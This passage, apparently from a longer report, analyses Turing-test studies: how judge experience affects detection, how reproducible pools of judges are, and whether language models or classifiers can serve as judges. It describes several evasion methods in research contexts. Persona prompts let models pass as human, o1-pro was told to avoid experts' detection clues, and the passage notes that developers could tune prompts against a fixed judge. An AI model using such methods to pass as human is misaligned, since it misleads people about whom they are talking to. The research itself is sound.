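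The other half looks like a real difference between the judges. When the rates for people and machines are combined, d′ rises from about 0.3 in first games to 0.6 in later ones against Dragon, and from 0.5 to 1.05 against November. The criterion barely changes for Dragon and moves only slightly towards "machine" for November. Dragon's fall of eight points could be due to chance, but November's fall of 15 points is unlikely to be. These figures don't show whether judges improved or whether those who kept playing were better to begin with. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare the first games of people who stayed with those of people who left.

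The judges' experience also distorted the comparison between the two prompts. Dragon's overall pass rate was 50% and November's was 31%, a gap of 19 points. Among first-time judges the gap was only eight points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Much of Dragon's lead arose because so many of its judges were beginners. Counting only first games would hardly change Dragon's pass rate, since beginners passed it 51% of the time.

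### No consistent predictor in 2025

In the five-minute three-party experiment of 2025, Jones and Bergen again asked judges about their background, and no answer predicted accuracy among both the students and the paid workers from Prolific. The Prolific workers became more accurate as they completed more games (p = 0.03), but the students did not. With so many survey questions tested in two groups, one or two results at this level would be expected by chance.

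This experiment was poorly suited to finding an effect of practice. Each person judged at most four games and didn't learn the answers until the end. The researchers also excluded the most practised judges, 23 people who said they had taken part in a similar experiment. In the Czech study of AI-written texts, people improved only when they received feedback.

The lack of an effect from knowledge is harder to explain, though the change of format may be part of the reason. If knowledge mainly made the 2023 judges more suspicious, it would have raised their scores when most partners were machines, but it would not help a judge choose between two witnesses.

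Another possibility is that the judges no longer differed enough in knowledge. The 2023 effect was mostly a gap between people with no knowledge and everyone else, and by 2025 there were probably fewer people with none. People also rate themselves by different standards, so a student who has read a few articles may claim to know more about language models than a programmer who uses them at work. Such errors make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

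The number of games also limits how small a difference an experiment can detect. If half the students were heavy chatbot users and half were light users, an experiment with 445 games would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points between them, but would usually miss a difference of five points. Jones and Bergen conclude that accuracy is fairly uniform across the population, even among people who do research with language models or talk to chatbots every day. Their data can rule out a very large advantage for frequent users, but not a modest one.

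The machines had also improved. Knowing how chatbots usually write helps little against a model instructed to write like a bored teenager, and the persona prompt instructed the models to keep most replies under five words. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, people could barely tell AI teammates from human ones. When judges notice so few differences, experienced and inexperienced judges will have similar scores unless the experienced ones know a clue the others miss.

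### Live and recorded conversations in 2026

The Finnish test of May 2026 suggests that ordinary chatbot use is not enough to make someone a good judge. Segersven and Henttonen expected Finns to recognise ChatGPT's writing partly because Finland has one of Europe's highest rates of AI use. Of the 66 people who registered, 55 used language models at least monthly, including 12 who used them daily. The judges still did no better than chance. The researchers did not link the questionnaire answers to the game results, so nobody can check whether the 12 daily users did better than the rest.

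*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports better results for human judges, who could generally tell which participants were artificial in short group discussions between humans and AI agents. A group chat gives a judge several people and several machines to compare, which may make up for a lack of experience. AI agents acting as judges did badly because they judged too many participants to be human.

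The largest reported effect of experience comes from a study of spoken dialogue. In *Human or Machine?*, 397 people listened to recorded dialogues of 20 to 60 seconds and decided whether the second speaker was human. Those most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those least familiar. Younger listeners also did better than older ones, which the researchers attribute to greater exposure to AI. Gender and education made little difference.

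These listeners did not question anyone, and the clues were mostly in the voice. The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people did, but they spoke with too regular a rhythm and intonation and seldom hesitated. A person who often talks to voice assistants may learn to notice these clues without becoming better at judging typed messages.

Suspicion may also have inflated the gap between the groups. About a third of the judgements were of human speakers, and the rest were of AI systems or synthetic voices reading a script. If the accuracy figures cover all of these, a listener who always answered "machine" would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the least familiar group. Separate figures for human and machine speakers would show how much of the 14.6-point difference came from skill.

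### Frequent ChatGPT users and long articles

Much stronger evidence that experience can help comes from a study of written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles, half by professional journalists and half by AI. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. The readers judged whether a human or AI had written each article, said how confident they were and explained their judgement. They received no training and never learned whether they were right.

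Five people read the first 60 articles. Four of them rarely or never used AI for writing and did little better than guessing. The fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited more people like the fifth and formed a group of five experts. On the same 60 articles, the results were:

| Readers | AI articles identified | Human articles mistaken for AI | d′ |
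|---|---|---|---|
| 4 non-experts | 57% | about 52% | 0.1 |
| 5 experts | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

If this had been a two-party test, GPT-4o would have had a pass rate of 43% with the non-experts and 7% with the experts. The non-experts were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39.

The experts' scores on these articles depend partly on how the researchers chose the experts. Ten frequent users of language models, all with a professional background in writing or editing, first took a test of five difficult articles, and five passed. To join the group, those five then had to judge at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly, and four did. Six of the ten frequent users therefore failed to qualify, and the selection rule guaranteed that the other four scored at least 90% on this batch.

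The other 240 articles are a fairer test, because the researchers did not use those results to select the experts. Individually, the five experts identified about 86% of the AI articles and mistook 6% of the human ones for AI. A majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Their skill also carried over to unfamiliar models. Most of them did well with articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including some who had never used it, and with articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, which came out during the study.

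How people use chatbots seems to matter more than how often. One of the four non-experts used chatbots daily, but not for writing. An editor who corrects AI drafts regularly reads text closely while knowing that AI wrote it, and so has labelled examples to learn from. Russell and colleagues found that the experts knew which words AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the non-experts were suspicious of any fancy word. The non-experts also took correct grammar as a sign of a human writer, although the professional journalists made more grammatical errors than the AI did.

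One experienced expert still followed the bad rule of treating slang and contractions as signs of a human, much as the Finnish judges treated colloquial Finnish. This expert had identified at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues the experts had described, the same expert identified none of its articles.

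These results don't carry over directly to short chats, partly because the articles were much longer. On average they had between about 630 and 820 words. A game in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test had 323 words in all, so the witness wrote perhaps 160. If each stretch of text offers an equally useful and independent clue, sensitivity grows with the square root of the length:

d′ for *n* stretches = √n × d′ for one stretch

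If clues did not overlap, an article four times as long as a witness's side of a chat would double a reader's d′. A judge who is right about the chat 62% of the time, without favouring either answer, has a d′ of 0.6. For the article, the same judge would have a d′ of 1.2 and be right 73% of the time. Real clues do overlap, so the gain from length would usually be smaller.

Length is therefore only part of the explanation. An article has an introduction, quotations and a conclusion, and AI writes all three in recognisable ways. A five-word reply has none of these, and little room for an overused word. The readers also spent five minutes or more on each article without having to think of questions, whereas a judge in a live game has only five minutes to both interview the witness and assess the answers. A live judge can ask follow-up questions, but few seem to use them well.

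### What judges expect a machine to be like

Experience also changes what people think a machine sounds like. A judge compares the witness with their ideas of how people and machines write. If the witness fits neither, the verdict may depend on which is closer.

Judges' familiarity with newer chatbots now helps ELIZA pass as human. In the 2023 test it passed 22% of the time, while the best version of GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the time. ELIZA's short, evasive replies lack the wordiness and eagerness to help that people associate with ChatGPT, and some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model. In 2025, one judge chose ELIZA over a real person because it was not helping, "which AI doesn't know how to do". Another was completely certain that ELIZA was a confused person with nothing to talk about.

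GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its games in the 2025 experiment, about the same as ELIZA's 23%. GPT-4o is far more capable, but it sounded like the assistants many judges already used.

Practice at the game may make ELIZA harder to recognise. In 2023, its pass rate was 15% with first-time judges and about 24% with judges who had played before, whereas the pass rates of Dragon and November were lower with experienced judges. Judges who have just met a series of language models may start looking only for language models. With 39 first games, though, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

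### A fixed machine and a public that keeps learning

If experience changes judges, the score of a frozen model like the one imagined earlier should drift as the public learns about it. Consider GPT-4.5 with its persona, whose 73% win rate in 2025 shows that judges were misreading a real difference between it and people. If a judge learned to read the same difference correctly, the machine's win rate with that judge would fall to 27%. When a share *q* of the public has learned this, the overall win rate is

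0.73(1 − q) + 0.27q = 0.73 − 0.46q

At first, the machine would appear more human than people. It would be indistinguishable from them when half of the public had learned to use the clue, and would clearly fail once everyone had. In a contest of 250 games, the unchanged machine would stop passing when about three-fifths of judges had learned. The calculation assumes that people can learn to use the clue as reliably as they now misuse it, which may be too optimistic.

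The decline would also depend on which models the public was learning about. If people moved on to newer models with different habits, their idea of a machine would change too, and the old model might become more convincing again, as ELIZA apparently has. The human witnesses would also change. Jones and Bergen quote the writer Brian Christian, once a human witness in such a contest, who expected people to respond to their first defeat by learning to be more recognisably human. People may equally pick up phrases from the chatbots they use, which would make humans and chatbots harder to tell apart.

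Researchers have discussed this drift more than they have measured it. *Human or Machine?* predicts that growing familiarity with AI could make the test harder for machines to pass. Its online platform can repeat the test over time, but the published results are from a single round that ended in September 2025. The platform behind *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* also lets people take part more than once.

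Jones and Bergen's experiments come close to measuring public learning, because they reused some programs. ELIZA's pass rate was 22% in both late 2023 and May 2024. GPT-4, with similar instructions to play a young, sassy person, scored 50% and then 54%. These figures show no sign of public learning, but the experiments were only about six months apart, and the judges came from social media the first time and from Prolific the second.

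The two three-party contests with Prolific workers point towards learning, since LLaMa and ELIZA both won less often in the later one. If the two falls are independent, chance would produce a combined result this strong only about 2% of the time. But the later games were also longer, which may have caused the drop.

A direct measurement would use the same transcripts each year with new judges recruited in the same way, so that neither the machine nor the human witnesses could change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 45% between two years, a researcher would need about 390 judges per year, each giving one verdict. Detecting a fall of five points would take about 1,570 per year. Such a study would measure changes in how people read conversations, but would miss any improvement in the questions they ask. To measure that, researchers would have to run live games with a model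 they could keep unchanged. LLaMa-3.1 is suitable because anyone can download and store it, which is not possible with GPT-4.5.

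## Whether a standard group of judges can be fixed

Judges' skill varies with their background and changes with experience, so organisers might want a standard group of judges whose verdicts can be compared across places and times. The published results look discouraging. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 36 of the 37 judges (97%) in Temtsin and colleagues' machine games identified GPT-4-Turbo. Restrepo Echavarría (2025) reported a similarly high detection rate for an older model. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, San Diego students identified GPT-4.5 only 31% of the time when it was given a persona.

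### Why two experiments disagree

The choice of judges is only one of the differences between the Canterbury and San Diego experiments.

| | Temtsin and colleagues | Jones and Bergen, five-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1, GPT-4o and ELIZA |
| Persona | Canterbury student who writes formally but makes frequent grammar mistakes | Introverted young person who uses slang, or none |
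| Time | No limit, 14 minutes on average | Up to 5 minutes |
| Judges | University of Canterbury, excluding computer science and philosophy | San Diego undergraduates and Prolific workers |
| Setting | In person, on two laptops, after practice | Online, in two windows |
| Games per judge | One | Up to four |
| Task | Label one party "human" and the other "computer" | Pick the human |
| Pass mark | Judges' success when men imitate women | 50% |
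| Number of games | 37 | 1,023 |

The machine and its prompt probably explain most of the disagreement. Jones and Bergen's closest match to GPT-4-Turbo was GPT-4o without a persona, which San Diego students identified in 83% of games. That is 14 points below the Canterbury result, while the students' score against GPT-4.5 with its persona is 66 points below. In samples this small, chance alone would produce a 14-point gap about 4% of the time, and the differences in every other row of the table could also have contributed to it.

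Temtsin and colleagues also told GPT-4-Turbo to wait before answering, as a person would. A language model can't delay its own replies, so unless the software added a pause, judges may have noticed how quickly the answers arrived.

Temtsin and colleagues attribute their different conclusion to the lack of a time limit. Only four of their 74 games ended within five minutes. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, but with only one wrong verdict in the machine games, a relationship could hardly have shown up. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games are better evidence about the effect of time, and two language models still passed in them. The pass marks don't explain the disagreement either. Canterbury judges identified the man in 16 of the 37 man–woman games (43%), which is not reliably different from 50%, so both experiments in effect used the same mark.

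Something similar happened in a larger study when the researchers changed the machine. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues' *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026) included live games in which a judge questioned a person and a program. The study's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time. The model sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI, and its replies differed in length and speed from those of people typing on their phones. The researchers then ran 188 more trials with 28 judges and a LLaMA model whose safeguards they had disabled, and judges began to make mistakes.

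### What it means to reproduce a result

A standard group of judges is really a rule for choosing judges. The rule makes results reproducible if the same machine gets about the same score at each of three steps:

1. The organiser repeats the contest with new judges from the same pool.
2. Another organiser builds a new pool by following the same rule.
3. Someone follows the rule again years later.

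The first step mainly requires enough judges. Suppose 200 judges each play one game against a machine whose true pass rate is 50%. The result has a standard error of 3.5 points, and two such results typically differ by about 5. If pools built to the same rule also vary by 11 points around their average, as in the earlier illustration, results from two different pools typically differ by

√2 × √(3.5² + 11²) ≈ 16 points

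With 2,000 judges in each pool, the typical difference within a pool falls to less than 2 points, but the difference between pools hardly changes, and only a tighter rule can reduce it.

A group's average verdict can repeat even when individual judges disagree, as they often do. Rathi and colleagues had undergraduates read transcripts of games that other undergraduates had judged, and the readers agreed with the original verdict 68% of the time. In an earlier experiment, undergraduates read transcripts of games played by judges recruited through social media and agreed with them 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. People from the same pool may agree more because they share ideas about how humans and machines write, although the two experiments also used different conversations.

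### A specified sample of the public

The simplest rule is to use ordinary people as judges, for example 300 adults who represent a country's population and do not work with AI. With that many judges, the first step should succeed.

The second step may be easier than the gap between San Diego students and Prolific workers suggests. Zhang and colleagues gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and people in their laboratory the same tests, in which judges read an image caption, a word association or a conversation and said whether it came from a human or an AI. The two groups did about equally well on captions and associations. On conversations, the laboratory group was slightly more accurate than the Mechanical Turk workers and a third group from Prolific.

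However, judges in these tests averaged only 53% to 57% correct, which is so close to guessing that it leaves little room for one pool to do better than another. All the groups also judged the same answers, whereas in Jones and Bergen's contest the human witnesses changed along with the judges. A rule for live contests would therefore need to specify the witnesses as carefully as the judges.

Screening can make pools of judges more alike, but it also makes them less representative of the public. Zhang and colleagues accepted only native English speakers, and their Mechanical Turk workers needed at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 95% approval rating. They also inserted trials with an obvious answer, such as a caption that repeated one word, to catch people who weren't paying attention.

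This standard fails at the third step. Even if a rule selects the same kinds of people in ten years, they will not have the same experience of chatbots as today's judges. An organiser could exclude everyone who has used a chatbot, but the remaining group will probably become smaller and more unusual over time.

This matters little to a regulator who wants to know how many people a model could deceive this year, but a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether machines have improved since the last contest.

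### Expert panels in bets and forecasting questions

People who bet on the Turing test need rules that can still settle the bet years later. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Under the rules set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), a committee of three chooses three judges "using its best judgment". One committee member represents each side, and the third represents the "middle ground". The rules don't require the judges to be either experts or laypeople.

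The rules are stricter about other matters. Judges must not know the three human witnesses, personally or by reputation. Every judge must also be a "Human", defined as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer. Read literally, this would stop a judge from using detection software.

Each judge interviews the computer and the three human witnesses for two hours apiece, calls each one human or machine, and ranks all four. To pass, the computer must fool at least two of the three judges and have a median rank at least as high as that of two of the human witnesses. The ranking guards against judges who call everyone human.

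Three judges are too few to reproduce a result even at the first step. If the computer fools each judge with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that it fools at least two is

3p² − 2p³

A computer that fools 40% of suitable judges would meet this condition with 35% of panels, so two panels chosen independently from the same pool would disagree about that computer 46% of the time.

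The rules also give the computer's side more than one chance. Kurzweil may call for earlier sessions if he finds the funding, and a pass in any session before the end of 2029 wins the bet. The foundation that administers the bet can refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one. A computer that fools 20% of judges would fool at least two of the three judges in about 10% of sessions. With three sessions and a new panel each time, its chance of doing so at least once is 28%, though it would also have to meet the ranking condition to pass.

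By October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance, without knowing who the judges would be.

The forecasting website Metaculus hosts that question and another with a more definite rule about judges, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The conversation must last at least two hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and human witnesses have an expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the machine and the human witnesses do their best to prove that they are human. In October 2025, the forecast date for a pass was May 2029.

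These judges would be hard to fool, but the pass mark is low. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five witnesses, half the judges need to rate it above only one of them. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a machine could pass with a d′ as high as about 1.15. In a three-party test, a machine with the same d′ would win only about 21% of the time, close to ELIZA's score with lay judges. A perfect imitation would beat at least one of the five witnesses five times out of six.

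At the second step, the organiser largely decides what counts as "expert-level understanding". One organiser might invite professors of machine learning, while another might invite people whose job is to try to make chatbots misbehave. In Zhang and colleagues' reading tests, 33 AI experts recognised AI-generated answers more often than other judges did, but were not significantly better at recognising human ones.

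A qualifying test, like the one Russell and colleagues used to choose their expert readers, would be a firmer rule than a job title.

The Metaculus rule partly allows for the third step by calling for experts on the AI of the day. A panel in 2035 would then be up to date, but it would know different things from a panel in 2026, and a qualifying test would need new questions. The difficulty of passing would therefore change under the same rule.

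Rules that depend on an institution also become unusable if the institution ends. The Loebner Prize offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that convinced half the jury that it was human. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* eventually resolved as "Ambiguous". The contest has ended, so there is no longer a Loebner jury to convince.

### The best judge anyone can find

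Under a third rule, a machine would fail as soon as one judge could reliably identify it. Organisers would no longer need a representative group, because the result would not depend on the average judge's opinion.

In theory, this standard has a precise meaning. Suppose that half the hidden parties are machines, and that a judge asks one question and knows how often people and the machine give each possible answer. The best possible accuracy is then

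½ + t/2

where *t*, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of frequencies are. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when no answer ever comes from both. If the machine answers "yes" 60% of the time and people do so 40% of the time, *t* is 0.2, and no judge can be right more than 60% of the time from that answer alone.

A machine would satisfy every possible judge only if *t* were close to 0 for every question and every conversation leading up to it. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, define a similar condition and point out that there is no good way to test it, because there are infinitely many possible conversations. An organiser can therefore only report that nobody has found a successful judge yet.

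A machine's failure is therefore easier to reproduce than a pass. If a judge can identify the machine, other organisers can check the result by inviting the same judge or learning the judge's method. A pass depends on how hard the organiser searched for such a judge, and another organiser with more money or better ideas may later find one.

The search can also produce false alarms. If 1,000 people each judge 20 games against a machine that nobody can detect, about six of them will be right at least 16 times by luck. The organiser would have to test those six again on new games, where the chance that any of them would do as well is only about 3%.

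### A program as the judge

A stored program is the closest thing to a reusable judge. Given the same transcript and settings, it should produce the same verdict almost every time, whoever runs it. This completes the first two steps, provided the organisers specify more than the program's name.

In early experiments, language models were poor judges. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 online test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then leading models. GPT-3.5 was right 31% of the time and GPT-4 36%, compared with 65% for the people who had conducted the conversations. GPT-4 answered "human" for 35% of the transcripts with real people and about 62% of those with machines, which gives a d′ of about −0.7 and almost no bias toward either answer.

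GPT-4's accuracy rose substantially, to 58%, when the researchers showed it a sample of 50 transcripts in a row and kept its earlier verdicts and reasons in view. They did not tell it whether any verdict was right.

In 2025 Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge a new set of transcripts. It was right 49% of the time, against 60% for people reading the same transcripts, and they concluded that it was a significantly worse judge. But GPT-4o called 92% of real people human and 75% of machines human, which gives a d′ of about 0.7, the same as the human readers'. It scored lower because it was strongly biased towards answering "human" (a criterion of about −1.0) when almost two-thirds of the witnesses were machines.

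GPT-4 had got people and machines the wrong way round, while GPT-4o could tell them apart but called nearly all of them human. Different transcripts may explain part of the contrast. Still, an organiser who replaced an old model with its successor could not assume the standard had stayed the same.

Statistical detectors need no instructions. One measured how predictable a witness's words were to a small language model, and was right 62% of the time on the 2024 transcripts. Another measured how small changes of wording affected that predictability, and was right 69% of the time. The researchers chose each detector's cut-off using the same transcripts, so both figures are probably a little high. The first detector was right about the most convincing version of GPT-4 only 47% of the time.

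The study in Nature Human Behaviour compared the two kinds of judge on a much larger scale, with 1,916 people, 10 AI judges and 72,191 tests. Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled answers. In the table, the pass rate is the share of AI answers that judges took for human, and the d′ values are derived from the published percentages.

| Task | Pass rate with people | People's d′ | Pass rate with classifier | Classifier's d′ |
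|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 54% | 0.3 | 17% | 1.5 |
| Conversation | 53% | 0.3 | 33% | 0.8 |
| Naming objects in an image | 37% | 0.4 | 28% | 1.9 |
| Looking at an image (eye movements) | 50% | 0.3 | 20% | 1.6 |

The classifier did better even on conversations, though it saw only single sentences and people saw the whole exchange. People did better on only one of the study's six tasks, deciding whether a human or an AI had named the main colour of an image.

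However, the classifiers had trained on far more examples than people had seen. When Zhang and colleagues retrained them on only as many examples as people saw in a short training session, people did better on captions and colours, the classifiers did better on word associations, objects and eye movements, and the two were about equal on conversations.

A fixed classifier also has trouble with machines it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on some AI models and tested them on others. The classifiers still beat people on captions and word associations, but did slightly worse than people on conversations. GPTZero had a similar weakness with ELIZA. An organiser who keeps one classifier for ten years will mostly use it on models built after it was trained.

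Language models can judge unfamiliar machines without retraining, but the result depends on which model judges. Mitropolsky and colleagues ran contests in which one language model posed as another and a third tried to detect the impostor. They used four fixed judges, with ten trials for each pairing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separated the better imitators from the worse ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B produced no clear ranking. The target was always another model, so these results don't measure how well program judges recognise people.

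The instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In the main version of the game, the judge tries to tell another copy of itself from an impostor. Mitropolsky and colleagues first reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and only one of nine results changed by more than chance would explain. They then banned questions about identity and told the judge to ignore style. In another version, they also told it to ask difficult questions. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 was right about each hidden model.

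| Hidden model | Original instructions | Identity and style clues banned | Same ban, with difficult questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro posing as Claude | 22 of 40 (55%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Qwen3 32B posing as Claude | 24 of 25 (96%) | 7 of 25 (28%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Ministral 8B posing as Claude | 25 of 25 (100%) | 24 of 25 (96%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Another copy of Claude | 39 of 40 (98%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

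The ban raised Gemini's pass rate from 45% to 96%, although neither Gemini nor the underlying judge changed. The effect varied with the judge and the impostor, so no single correction could undo it. A standard based on a language model would have to specify the model's exact instructions, its settings and the number of questions it may ask.

The third step depends on whether the program still exists. Companies can update or withdraw the models they host, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, but anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights. Of the four fixed judges, an organiser could store only DeepSeek and Qwen, the two that failed to rank the imitators.

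A judge that never changes is also easier to study and defeat. When Mitropolsky and colleagues let Gemini question a copy of Claude before the game, Gemini's imitation went from clearly detectable to almost undetectable. Claude was both the judge and the model being imitated in that experiment, but a developer with a copy of any fixed judge could test thousands of prompts against it and keep the one that passed most often. The judge's verdicts would still be reproducible, but they would be a poorer guide to how people would judge the same machine.

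### Reference machines and a described pool

Organisers can also do without a standard group and report every score as the result of a particular pool of judges. Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026), a news report on Jones and Bergen's published paper, opens by saying that models with a persona fooled human judges more than half of the time. LLaMa with a persona fooled the Prolific workers that often, but not the students.

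A useful description of a pool would cover how the organisers recruited and paid the judges, their ages and languages, their experience with chatbots and with the game, and what the organisers told them. It would still be incomplete, because nobody knows all the traits that make a good judge. Organisers can therefore measure the pool's skill directly by including human witnesses and one or more reference machines that stay the same from contest to contest.

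Many experiments already use ELIZA as a baseline. Suppose two pools of judges give a new machine different scores, and one pool also mistook ELIZA for a person much more often. That pool may have been less attentive, or its human witnesses less convincing. Comparing the new machine with ELIZA within each pool removes part of this difference, because both machines faced the same judges and the same kind of witness.

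Jones and Bergen's three-party results show how this could work. LLaMa with its persona had a win rate of 45% with students, 65% with the first group of Prolific workers and 56% with the second. Its d′ was lower than ELIZA's by about 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6 respectively. These gaps have margins of error of 0.5 or 0.6, so they are consistent with a single value. By this measure, LLaMa was a much better imitator than ELIZA in every group, whether or not it passed.

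Organisers would need about 250 extra games against a reference machine to measure its win rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points either way.

Organisers also can't tell much about how judges will do against a strong machine by testing them only on one weak reference machine. As a judge in 2024, GPT-4 identified ELIZA every time but identified the most convincing GPT-4 witness only 29% of the time. The undergraduates who read the same transcripts were right 85% of the time about ELIZA and 22% of the time about that witness. Organisers therefore also need a language model they can store, such as LLaMa-3.1, among the references.

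Reference machines would not settle whether a machine has passed. If it reaches 50% with one pool of judges but not with a more skilled pool, the difference in skill explains the disagreement but doesn't determine which pool should count. The references also don't stay equally hard to detect, because people's idea of a machine changes. If newer machines' scores rise relative to ELIZA's over ten years, the machines may have improved, or the public may have become better at spotting ELIZA.

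The human witnesses will change over those years too. Organisers could allow for this by asking each new pool of judges to assess a set of stored transcripts as well as its live games. They would have to keep part of the set private, or future judges might already have read the transcripts and future models might have been trained on them.
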